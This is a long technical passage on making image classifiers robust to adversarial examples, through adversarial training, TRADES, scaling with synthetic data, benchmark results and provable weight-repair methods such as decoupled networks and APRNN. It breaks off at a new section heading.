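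The loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a small ReLU network in which the repair may change only one parameter, θ. Any θ up to 1 would satisfy the specification for every input, but J is lower when θ is at least 2. If the loop starts at θ = 2, the verifier may return x = 0 as a worst counterexample. Correcting it raises θ to 3, but then x = 1 is a counterexample. Correcting that one raises θ to 4, and this continues forever. Pixel values are bounded, so this can't happen when the network's inputs are images.

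A poor choice of counterexamples can also keep the loop from ending, even for a linear model with bounded inputs. Let the output be θ − x, where x lies between 0 and 1, and require it to be at least zero. The smallest valid θ is 1. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, the loop finds this value in one round. But a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. The loop sets θ to each of these values in turn, so θ never gets past 1/2 and never reaches 1.

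Neither argument settles the question for neural networks with bounded inputs, which is the case that matters for images. The worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change, so counting corners doesn't work. The proof that the loop may run forever doesn't apply either, because the counterexamples can't grow without limit.

The loop has worked in practice on small networks. Boetius and colleagues report in a talk that it never ran for ever in their experiments, which included 50 repairs of an MNIST network, all successful. Stopping at the first counterexample was faster in 86% of the MNIST repairs, although searching for the worst one more often led to fewer rounds. Attacking with PGD first, and calling the verifier only after the attack had failed, was faster still. These repairs used an optimisation method that enforces the constraints, so they are weak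 evidence about plain retraining, which only pushes the network towards labelling the listed inputs correctly.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training runs the search at every training step instead of waiting until training has finished. Mądry and colleagues stated its aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's best result on one image, and E is the average over the training images. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ = 0. For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the following settings for one iteration:

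1. Take a batch of 1,024 images with their correct labels.
2. Change every pixel value by a random amount of at most 8/255.
3. Run ten steps of PGD on each image, with a step size of 2/255 and the weights fixed.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
6. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

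In the earlier linear classifier, both weights start at 1 and the attack finds (0.5, −0.75). One training update on this adversarial example, with cross-entropy loss and a step size of 1, raises w₁ to 1.28 and lowers w₂ to 0.58. The smallest margin within the budget rises from −0.25 to 0.21, so the single update corrects this image. An ordinary training step on the clean image would have raised the weights to 1.22 and 1.04, increasing the classifier's reliance on the fragile second input.

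Adversarial training must recompute the attack at every iteration. If w₂ fell below zero, the next attack would raise x₂ instead of lowering it, and the next update would push w₂ back up. This keeps w₂ near zero, whereas retraining on a stored example pushed it past zero to −1.

Unlike the counterexample loop, adversarial training keeps no list of past examples and has no test for when to stop. PGD may also miss the true maximum, so the final network has no guarantee. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

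### The TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only altered images. Zhang and colleagues, who divided the error under attack into natural error and boundary error, proposed a loss with a term for each. It is called TRADES:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second term, p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network computes for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which measures how far a list of probabilities q is from a list p. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises any large change in the probabilities near the image, even when the network misclassifies the clean image.

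Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 after the attack, with one other class taking the rest. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5, so the total is about 1.24, and most of it comes from the change under attack. A larger β gives robustness more weight relative to clean accuracy.

An early version of the public leaderboard from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists results under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used TRADES with the same architecture as Mądry and colleagues and reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy. Their network was two points less accurate than the earlier one on clean images and nine points more accurate under attack. Some of the gain may not come from the TRADES loss function. Rice and colleagues reached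 53.42% robust accuracy in 2020 without TRADES, mainly by stopping the training early, although their network was twice as wide.

### Why single-step training can collapse

Replacing PGD with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one step, saves computing. This can work for a while, but then the network's accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to almost zero, even though the network still withstands the single-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

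It happens because the training checks only one point on the edge of the budget. Suppose that the margin along the attack direction is

m(δ) = |4δ − 2| − 1, for δ between 0 and 1.

The margin is 1 on the clean image (δ = 0) and 1 again at the full budget (δ = 1), but −1 halfway. The margin initially falls as δ increases from 0, so the single-step attack jumps straight to δ = 1, where the network still classifies the image correctly. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches δ = 0.5 after two steps, and the network misclassifies the image there. Two ReLUs are enough to produce this shape. Training only against single-step attacks can therefore lower the training loss by producing a margin with this shape, without making the network robust.

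The risk grows with the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on CIFAR-100 at four budgets, using AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy. N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds random noise before the step, reached 22.68%, 14.57% and 10.30% at the three smaller budgets, at most about one point below ten-step PGD training. At the largest budget, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while PGD training kept 4.13%. Adding a safeguard called AAER raised N-FGSM's accuracy at that budget to 3.46%.

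Single-step training can therefore be a reasonable way to save computation when the allowed perturbations are small, as long as someone regularly tests the network with PGD during training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues reached 43.21% robust accuracy in 2020 with single-step attacks from random starting points. This was less than one point below the result by Mądry and colleagues, who used a much larger network.

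### Why robust accuracy overfits

When a network is trained with many-step attacks, its accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images, but on the test images it peaks partway through training and then declines. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, by Rice and colleagues, studies this problem. Clean accuracy on the test images may still be improving at that point, so an engineer who watches only clean accuracy will miss the decline.

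The usual remedy is to set aside some images, attack them at intervals during training, and keep the weights that gave the highest robust accuracy. A lack of data is a plausible cause of the decline in robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues' theory implies that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. After many passes, a large network can memorise how to resist attacks on its particular training images, much as Nakkiran's network lost its robustness while it memorised wrong labels.

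### More data and larger networks

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from training on more images, which should help if too little data is part of the problem. Carmon and colleagues used extra unlabelled photographs in 2019. Gowal and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without extra photographs in 2020. From 2021, Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues used synthetic images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. Wang and colleagues used better diffusion models in 2023.

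The first row of the table comes from the earlier leaderboard. The other rows use the leaderboard figures in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the benchmark's project page. All the networks are WideResNets, a common type of convolutional network. The first number in each name is the depth in layers, and the second is the width relative to a basic version.

| Network | Extra images | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
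|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | Photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | None | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | Photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
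| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | Synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In the clearest comparison, between the two networks from 2020, extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and clean accuracy by almost six. Raising one often lowers the other when the data and the network stay the same, but more data can improve both.

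Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this can go. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, using seven sets of images of different quality. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once. They then fitted several formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula is

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

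where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a, b and E are constants. L is the TRADES loss on test images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither affects E. With lower-quality images, both B and E change, so poor data can limit a network however much of it there is.

The formulas suggested that earlier networks were too large for the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this using the same amount of training computation as Wang and colleagues. Their network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for Wang's network with 267 million. They used more computation to train their best network, with 500 million training samples drawn from about 300 million different synthetic images and the CIFAR-10 originals. At ten attack steps per sample, this training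 required about five billion gradient computations on 32 × 32 pixel images.

Scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem. According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. This extrapolation is uncertain, but the formulas predicted the results of training runs not used to fit them.

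### How people did on the same images

The predicted ceiling of 90% raises the question of whether a perfect score is possible. Under AutoAttack, the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including those it mislabelled without the attack. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions of these images, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, also labelled the altered versions.

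On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, 25 points lower than for the clean ones. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the altered images correctly, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

Some attacks changed what the picture showed. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong label as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

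The trial suggests that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, because the original label no longer fits the altered picture. Training a network to give that label would teach it a mistake. But the three participants came from the research team, so they are a small and unrepresentative group, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people. The estimate for people therefore doesn't measure human robustness to attack. Even on the generous count, the network is 17 points behind.

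### The RobustBench standings

The leaderboard accepts only networks that AutoAttack can test fairly. According to Ecosyste.ms, these networks must have usable gradients, contain no random components, and run no optimisation while classifying an image. The organisers also welcome adaptive attacks by outsiders, as *RobustBench* (2020) explains, and record the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. Every score comes from fresh attacks on images the network did not train on.

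The table shows the leading entries in the copy of the project page, which Ecosyste.ms dates to March 2025 or earlier. MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, removes small variations from the features of an already robust network. MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, combines a robust network with an ordinary one. The leading ImageNet entries are by Xu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. ConvNeXt-L is convolutional, while Swin-L is a transformer, which compares image patches with one another instead of sliding filters across the image.

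| Test | Entry | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| | MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| | Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Xu and colleagues | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
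| | Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| | MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| | Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| | Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The best purely convolutional network on ImageNet is only about one point behind the best transformer. Attacks still fool even the leading CIFAR-10 network on more than a fifth of the images it labels correctly when they are clean.

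The standings appear to have changed little since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, says the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. But Bunzel gives MeanSparse higher scores, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, which would put it first on both. Bunzel's clean accuracies match those in the table, so these are probably the same networks. If so, the lower figures are closer to the true values, since measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

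Bunzel mainly studied how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. He compared 186 of them with ordinary networks, using the published accuracy of exactly the same architecture where he could. The robust networks averaged 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. These averages include many older networks, and the ordinary networks came from papers with different training recipes.

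The leading robust CIFAR-10 network is only 1.1 points below the ordinary one in the table on clean accuracy. This gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the robust network is far larger and had synthetic data, and the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained adversarially in 2020 has 34.96% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 64.02%, which is 12.5 points below the 76.52% reached with ordinary training.

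### Fine-tuning a network that is already trained

Full adversarial training replaces the faulty network with a new one. To repair the existing network instead, an engineer can use adversarial fine-tuning, which starts from the current weights and runs the same min-max iterations for a short time, usually with smaller steps. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on a list of found examples, it computes new attacks at every iteration.

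Adversarial fine-tuning could take much less compute than adversarial training from scratch. Suppose the original training took 100 passes through the data. At nine times the compute per pass, adversarial training from scratch for 100 passes would take as much compute as 900 ordinary passes. Ten passes of adversarial fine-tuning would take as much as 90, less than the original training. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong reported in 2020 that such fine-tuning could match full adversarial training with roughly a tenth of the compute. They compared it with the methods of the time, before large synthetic data sets improved the results of full training.

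Before retraining, an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of about zero, and the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that it relies heavily on fragile patterns. Its early layers extract those patterns, so retraining the network briefly, or retraining only its last layers, may leave much of the weakness in place. When Guidotti and colleagues repaired only the final part of their networks, a fresh attack still succeeded.

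The earlier training also matters. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues reached 54.92% robust accuracy and 87.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning a network first trained on a larger collection of images. This was better than the result with TRADES, even though their network was slightly shallower. But the first stage of their training was already adversarial, so the result is better evidence that extra data helps than that fine-tuning can repair a network trained without adversarial examples. An engineer without the original training images would also have to find substitutes, since adversarial fine-tuning needs a broad set of labelled images to attack.

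### Attacks and changes outside the training

A network that resists one attack may still be fooled by another. Training on the examples of a specific attack can overfit to that attack, according to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), and the single-step collapse is an extreme case. Training with many-step PGD generalizes much better to other attacks with the same norm and budget. Bartoldson and colleagues note that robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack tends to be only about one point higher than under AutoAttack's mix of methods. RobustBench lists results from both AutoAttack and the developers' own attacks for four networks by Gowal and colleagues, and the two sets of results differ by at most 0.06 points.

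Protection under one norm carries over only partly to another, so a network repaired for one norm needs a new test under the other. If a network withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, it also withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 8/255, or 0.031, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 distance. But the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, sixteen times as large. Within that budget, an attacker can change a few values by far more than the 8/255 used in ℓ∞ training. The leaderboard therefore ranks ℓ2 robustness separately, and researchers generally train separate networks for it.

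Adversarial training can make natural changes such as fog more harmful. In an example on the benchmark's project page, an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 heavily fogged CIFAR-10 images, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The last was the network by Rice and colleagues, which had 53.42% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. Repairing a road-sign classifier this way might make it safer against tiny digital alterations but worse in bad weather.

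Although fog is an unfavourable case, the same page reports that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, including noise and blur. The ordinary network averages 73.46% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while two versions of a network by Rebuffi and colleagues reach 82.82% after ℓ∞ training and 88.23% after ℓ2 training. Both had extra training images, which may account for part of the gain. Methods designed specifically for corruptions do better still, reaching up to 92.78%.

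## Can new weights be computed that correct the discovered examples?

Retraining adjusts the weights in many small steps and may still leave some of the known adversarial examples mislabeled. An engineer can instead write the correct labels as constraints and solve for weights that satisfy them while changing the network as little as possible. Any exact solution is guaranteed to label the listed inputs correctly.

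### Why solving for weights is hard

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that has one input and one output. For inputs of zero or more, its output is

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at −1. If one weight is changed from 1 to 2, the last term becomes ReLU(2x − 1), and the right-hand part of the graph slopes upwards instead of lying flat. The change also moves the point where this ReLU turns on from x = 1 to x = 0.5, so it affects inputs on which the neuron used to be inactive.

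For a fixed input, the output is therefore not a linear function of the weight. At x = 0.75, a weight of w contributes ReLU(0.75w − 1). Raising w from 1 to 1.33 has no effect, but beyond that the output rises by 0.75 for each unit increase in w. A solver has to consider both cases, and each additional neuron that might switch can double the number of cases, as in verification.

If the repair may change several layers, the problem also contains products of unknown weights. With an unknown weight v in the next layer, the term becomes v × ReLU(0.75w − 1), which contains the product vw whenever the neuron is active. Restricting the repair to one layer removes these products, but the ReLU still switches on or off depending on w. The single-layer problem is still NP-hard, and Sotoudeh and Thakur consider it infeasible in practice for the best SMT solvers.

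### Using a verifier to find the weights

A verifier normally holds the weights fixed and searches for an input that gets the wrong label. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) instead holds the misclassified input fixed and uses the verifier to search for changes to the weights of one layer. The outputs of the earlier layers stay constant, so the weight changes can be treated as the inputs of a new network. The verifier then determines whether any changes within a given limit produce the right label. Repeating the search with different limits finds the smallest sufficient change.

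To correct several inputs at once, the verifier needs a copy of this new network for each input, and its running time can grow exponentially with the total size of the copies. The problem is much easier if only the output layer changes, because no ReLU follows it. Minimising the largest change to any weight is then a linear program, in which a linear quantity is minimised subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle large linear programs well.

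Goldberger and colleagues give an example in which the last hidden layer has the values 0 and 2 and the two class scores are −2 and 2. Only the weights attached to the value 2 affect the scores. Raising one of them by 1 and lowering the other by 1 brings both scores to 0. This is the smallest solution, and it produces a tie because the constraint requires only that the right class score at least as high as the wrong one. An image corrected only to a tie could be mislabelled again after a tiny further change, so a sensible repair requires a positive margin, which needs a larger weight change.

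In their larger experiment, Goldberger and colleagues used watermarks, which are secret images that a network's owner trains it to label oddly so that stolen copies can be recognised. The network had one hidden layer of 150 ReLUs and classified MNIST digits. They computed the smallest change to its 1,500 output weights that would alter the label of a chosen watermark. This is nearly the same calculation as a repair, except that any new label would do, not just the correct one.

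Even minimal weight changes can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. When the largest single weight change was minimised, relabelling one image cut accuracy from 97% to 87% on average, relabelling five cut it to 59%, and relabelling all 100 cut it to 5%. Minimising the sum of the changes (the ℓ1 norm) preserved more accuracy on average, 94% after one image and 86% after five, but in the worst single-image case accuracy fell to 56%. In one example, the ℓ1 solution changed only one weight, while the other solution changed almost all 1,500. The images were watermarks, which the network had been deliberately trained to label oddly, so they may be harder to relabel than ordinary adversarial examples.

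Goldberger and colleagues also used the counterexample loop to try to make one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks satisfy a safety rule. They stopped after several days, while the verifier was still checking the network after its third modification. Sotoudeh and Thakur later described this as repairing three points in a few days, but at least some of that time was spent on verification, not computing new weights. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) later introduced 3M-DNN, a tool that can change several layers.

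### Repairing only the last layer of a convolutional network

Guidotti and Leofante had already tried a last-layer repair on convolutional networks in 2019. They left the convolution filters unchanged and replaced all the fully connected layers with a linear support vector machine. This classifier computes one weighted sum per class and is trained to place the boundary between each class and the rest as far as possible from the nearest examples.

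The replacement made the problem far smaller. In the MNIST network, the filters produce 800 numbers, or features, so ten classes need 8,000 weights instead of the 405,510 parameters in the old layers. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolution layers that produced 4,096 features. Its three fully connected layers held about 4.7 million parameters, and the new classifier had 40,960 weights. The swap did not reduce accuracy:

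| Data set | Original network | Linear support vector machine | Nonlinear version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.12% | 98.72% | 98.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.51% |

Guidotti and Leofante repaired only the linear version, since the nonlinear one would have needed a more complicated solver. Let h₁, …, h_d be the features of an adversarial example, wᵢⱼ the weight that connects feature j to class i, and tᵢ the score that class i ought to receive. The repair adds γᵢⱼ to each weight and solves

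minimise Σᵢⱼ |γᵢⱼ| + Σᵢ sᵢ

subject to tᵢ − sᵢ ≤ Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ)hⱼ ≤ tᵢ + sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every class i.

Each sᵢ is a slack variable, the error that remains in the score of class i. The program is convex, so any locally optimal solution is also globally optimal. The slack ensures that a solution always exists, but it also removes the guarantee that the new weights correct the example, because the optimal solution may leave so much error that the image still gets the wrong label.

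With a single adversarial example, the program is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the right class scores 2 too low and the strongest feature has value 4. Adding 0.5 to the weight on that feature raises the score by 2, which adds 0.5 to the objective and removes 2 in slack. A weaker feature would need a larger weight change for the same effect. If no feature were stronger than 1, the program would change nothing, because changing a weight would add at least as much to the objective as it removed in slack. The optimum therefore needs to change at most one weight per class, or ten of the 8,000 in the MNIST classifier. There is little reason to expect a repair that depends on the strongest feature of one image to protect against other attacks.

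For CIFAR-10, the 4,096 features had ten weights each, and the resulting 40,960 variables were too many for the solver. Guidotti and Leofante compared each feature's values on the original images with its values on the adversarial versions, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for differences between paired measurements. They kept only features with a p-value below 0.1. This left fewer than 6,000 variables, so the repair could adjust the weights on fewer than 600 features.

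The attacks used the fast gradient sign method, with budgets from 0.025 to 0.15 on MNIST and from 0.001 to 0.025 on CIFAR-10. Even the largest CIFAR-10 budget is smaller than the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). On MNIST, after a repair computed from a single adversarial example, the classifier correctly labeled at least 20% of the old adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 repair helped only slightly against the old examples.

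The repaired classifiers did not resist new attacks. They were less robust than the original convolutional networks, because replacing the fully connected layers had made the networks easier to attack and the repair did not make up for it.

The unrepaired classifiers also withstood some of the new adversarial examples computed against the repaired ones. Guidotti and Leofante suggest that the old and new examples belong to different categories, but call for further tests. A repair that makes the classifier less sensitive in one direction and more sensitive in another would produce this pattern. They also suggest that the narrowness of the protection might matter less against real attackers than against artificial ones. That is doubtful if the attacker can obtain the repaired weights, since a new attack with the fast gradient sign method takes little computation.

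Correcting every listed example would not have been strong evidence of robustness either. A linear classifier with 800 features can fit any labels, even random ones, to 800 images, provided that no image's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others. Perfect efficacy on a few hundred adversarial examples may therefore show only that the layer has enough free weights to fit them.

### Separating activation from value

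Sotoudeh and Thakur made the problem tractable in any layer by changing the network's structure. Their decoupled network contains two copies of the original, called channels. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on for a given input. The value channel computes the output using that on-off pattern. The two channels start with identical weights, so the decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes only the value channel.

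Leaving out the biases, the output of a ReLU network with L layers is

N(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁ x,

where each W holds the weights of a layer and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. In an ordinary network, changing a weight can change the D matrices. In the decoupled network, they depend only on the input and the original weights. If the repair changes just one W, everything else in the product stays constant, and the output is exactly

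N′(x) = N(x) + J_x Δ.

Here Δ lists the weight changes, and J_x, the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each score changes with each weight. The formula is exact for weight changes of any size, whereas such formulas are normally only approximations for small changes. Requiring the correct class to score higher than every other class gives a set of linear inequalities in Δ, and a linear program can find the solution with the smallest ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. If the inequalities have no solution, the solver proves it, which a failed training run can't do. The method also handles smooth activation functions, for which the value channel uses a tangent line instead of an on-off decision.

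The network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. Suppose that the specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first input and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let Δ₂ be the change to the weight inside ReLU(x), Δ₃ the change to the weight inside ReLU(x − 1), and Δ₄ the change to the constant in that term. (Δ₁ belongs to a neuron that is active only for negative inputs, so it has no effect here.) At x = 0.5 only ReLU(x) is on, and at x = 1.5 both are, which gives

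−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8,

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.

The first line requires Δ₂ to lie between 0.6 and 1. A larger Δ₂ increases the total change and makes the second line harder to satisfy, so the best choice is 0.6. The second line then requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7. Δ₃ has the larger coefficient, so the smallest change that satisfies this is Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. The total change is about 1.73, and the outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, both at the edge of the permitted range.

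The second channel is essential to this solution. In an ordinary network, the same weight changes would give −ReLU(1.6x) + ReLU(2.13x − 1). The last term would now turn on at x = 0.47 and raise the output at x = 0.5 from −0.8 to −0.73, which violates the specification.

The decoupled network avoids this error but introduces a jump in the output. Its activation channel still switches the last neuron on at x = 1, where the value channel now gives that neuron a value of 1.13 instead of 0, so the output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47. An ordinary ReLU network's output can be steep but never jumps. In an image classifier, such jumps could give an attacker new places where a tiny change to the image has a large effect on the scores.

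### The SqueezeNet test

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the method on the nine-class SqueezeNet, using up to all 752 of the commonly misclassified photographs described earlier. They compared it with plain fine-tuning, which trained all the weights on the same photographs, in batches of 2 or 16, until the network labelled every one correctly. In every reported test, both methods produced a network that correctly labelled all the photographs used for the repair.

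| Photographs | Drawdown, linear program | Time | Drawdown, fine-tuning (batches of 2 / 16) | Time (batches of 2 / 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 1 min 39 s | 10.2 / 8.2 points | 5 min / 9 min |
| 200 | 1.1 points | 2 min 51 s | 9.6 / 9.6 points | 12 min / 27 min |
| 400 | 5.1 points | 4 min 45 s | 13.8 / 11.1 points | 34 min / 1 h 9 min |
| 752 | 5.3 points | 8 min 28 s | 15.4 / 13.4 points | 1 h 22 min / 2 h 33 min |

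With all 752 photographs, the linear program reduced the number of correct answers on the roughly 500 ordinary test images by about 27, while fine-tuning reduced it by 67 to 77. The difference is too large to be a sampling accident. The comparison somewhat favors the linear program, though, because the table reports the best of the ten layers that Sotoudeh and Thakur tried, and they chose it by its drawdown on those same test images. The time in the table also covers only that layer. Solving all ten one after another took 4 hours and 10 minutes, longer than either fine-tuning run.

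In the 400-photograph test, repairs to early layers could cause much higher drawdown than repairs to later ones, so Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend starting near the end of the network. With all 752 photographs, repairs were found for seven of the ten layers. The attempt on one layer ran out of time, and the solver proved that no repair existed for the other two.

The network had misclassified these photographs without anyone perturbing them. The test is therefore only indirect evidence about adversarial examples, each of which has a nearly identical original that the network already labels correctly. An engineer could add those originals to the linear program as further constraints, but the SqueezeNet test does not show how much this would increase the drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur also did not measure generalisation on SqueezeNet, and none of their experiments attacked a repaired network.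 A lookup table of the 752 photographs and their correct labels would also have had 100% efficacy and no drawdown.

Fine-tuning can also do much better than it did here. In the foggy-digit test described earlier, its results depended heavily on the step size. With the larger steps, drawdown was between 31.4 and 56.0 points in the runs that finished, and one run never finished. With steps a fifth as large, drawdown was between 3.2 and 8.3 points. In the largest repair, which used 100 digits, fine-tuning with the smaller steps improved accuracy on other foggy digits by 60.0 points, with a drawdown of 3.2. The linear program improved it by 42.9 or 46.0 points, depending on the layer, with a drawdown of 2.4 or 5.9. With the smaller steps, fine-tuning thus generalised better than the linear program, but it couldn't guarantee the corrections for every amount of fog.

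### Keeping the original architecture

A decoupled network needs software that runs both channels, so an engineer can't load the new weights into the existing system. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removes the second channel. Its tool, APRNN, adds constraints that keep every ReLU from the repaired layer onwards in its original state, on or off, at each input to be corrected. As long as the new weights satisfy these constraints, the D matrices for those inputs don't change, and the ordinary network's output is again linear in the chosen layer's weights.

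In the small example, ReLU(x − 1) must stay off at x = 0.5. This requires 0.5(1 + Δ₃) − 1 + Δ₄ ≤ 0, or

0.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.5.

The solution for the decoupled network gives 0.57 on the left, so it is ruled out. The remaining solution with the smallest total weight change is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.2 and Δ₄ = −0.1, and the repaired network is −ReLU(1.6x) + ReLU(2.2x − 1.1). It gives −0.8 and −0.2 at the two inputs, as before, and its output has no jumps. Keeping the ordinary architecture raises the total weight change from 1.73 to 1.9.

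APRNN can make up for this by also changing the biases in all later layers. The problem stays linear because a bias is added to the sum and never multiplies an unknown weight. If the repair can also subtract 0.3 from the example network's final output, it needs only Δ₃ = 0.73 in the first layer, for a total change of 1.03. Tao and colleagues report that this extra freedom improves repairs in practice. Their objective differs slightly from Sotoudeh and Thakur's because it penalises changes to the outputs at the repair inputs as well as to the weights.

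APRNN's constraints on the ReLUs are sufficient for a repair but not necessary. Other weights might correct the inputs by switching some neurons on or off, but APRNN would not find them. An acceptable repair of the same layer may therefore exist even if the linear program has no solution.

The number of constraints can also be very large. A convolution layer with 65,536 ReLUs, like the CIFAR-10 layer with 64 filters discussed earlier, would need about 49 million inequalities to keep each ReLU in its current active or inactive state for 752 images. Repairing a layer near the output avoids most of these, since only the repaired layer and the layers after it need constraints.

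Tao and colleagues say that APRNN runs in polynomial time and can repair large ImageNet networks such as VGG19 and ResNet152. They report that it is faster, scales better and generalises better than the decoupled method on MNIST, ImageNet and ACAS Xu networks. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, applies the same principle to transformers. Their method also guarantees the labels of the images in the repair set and leaves the architecture unchanged.

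If a repair takes only minutes, an engineer can attack the repaired network, add the new adversarial examples to the linear program and solve it again. Each round adds constraints but no adjustable weights, so the program may eventually have no solution. With 752 photographs, it already had none for two of SqueezeNet's ten layers, and an attacker can choose from far more than 752 variants of a single image.

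## Can the neurons responsible for the errors be found and adjusted?

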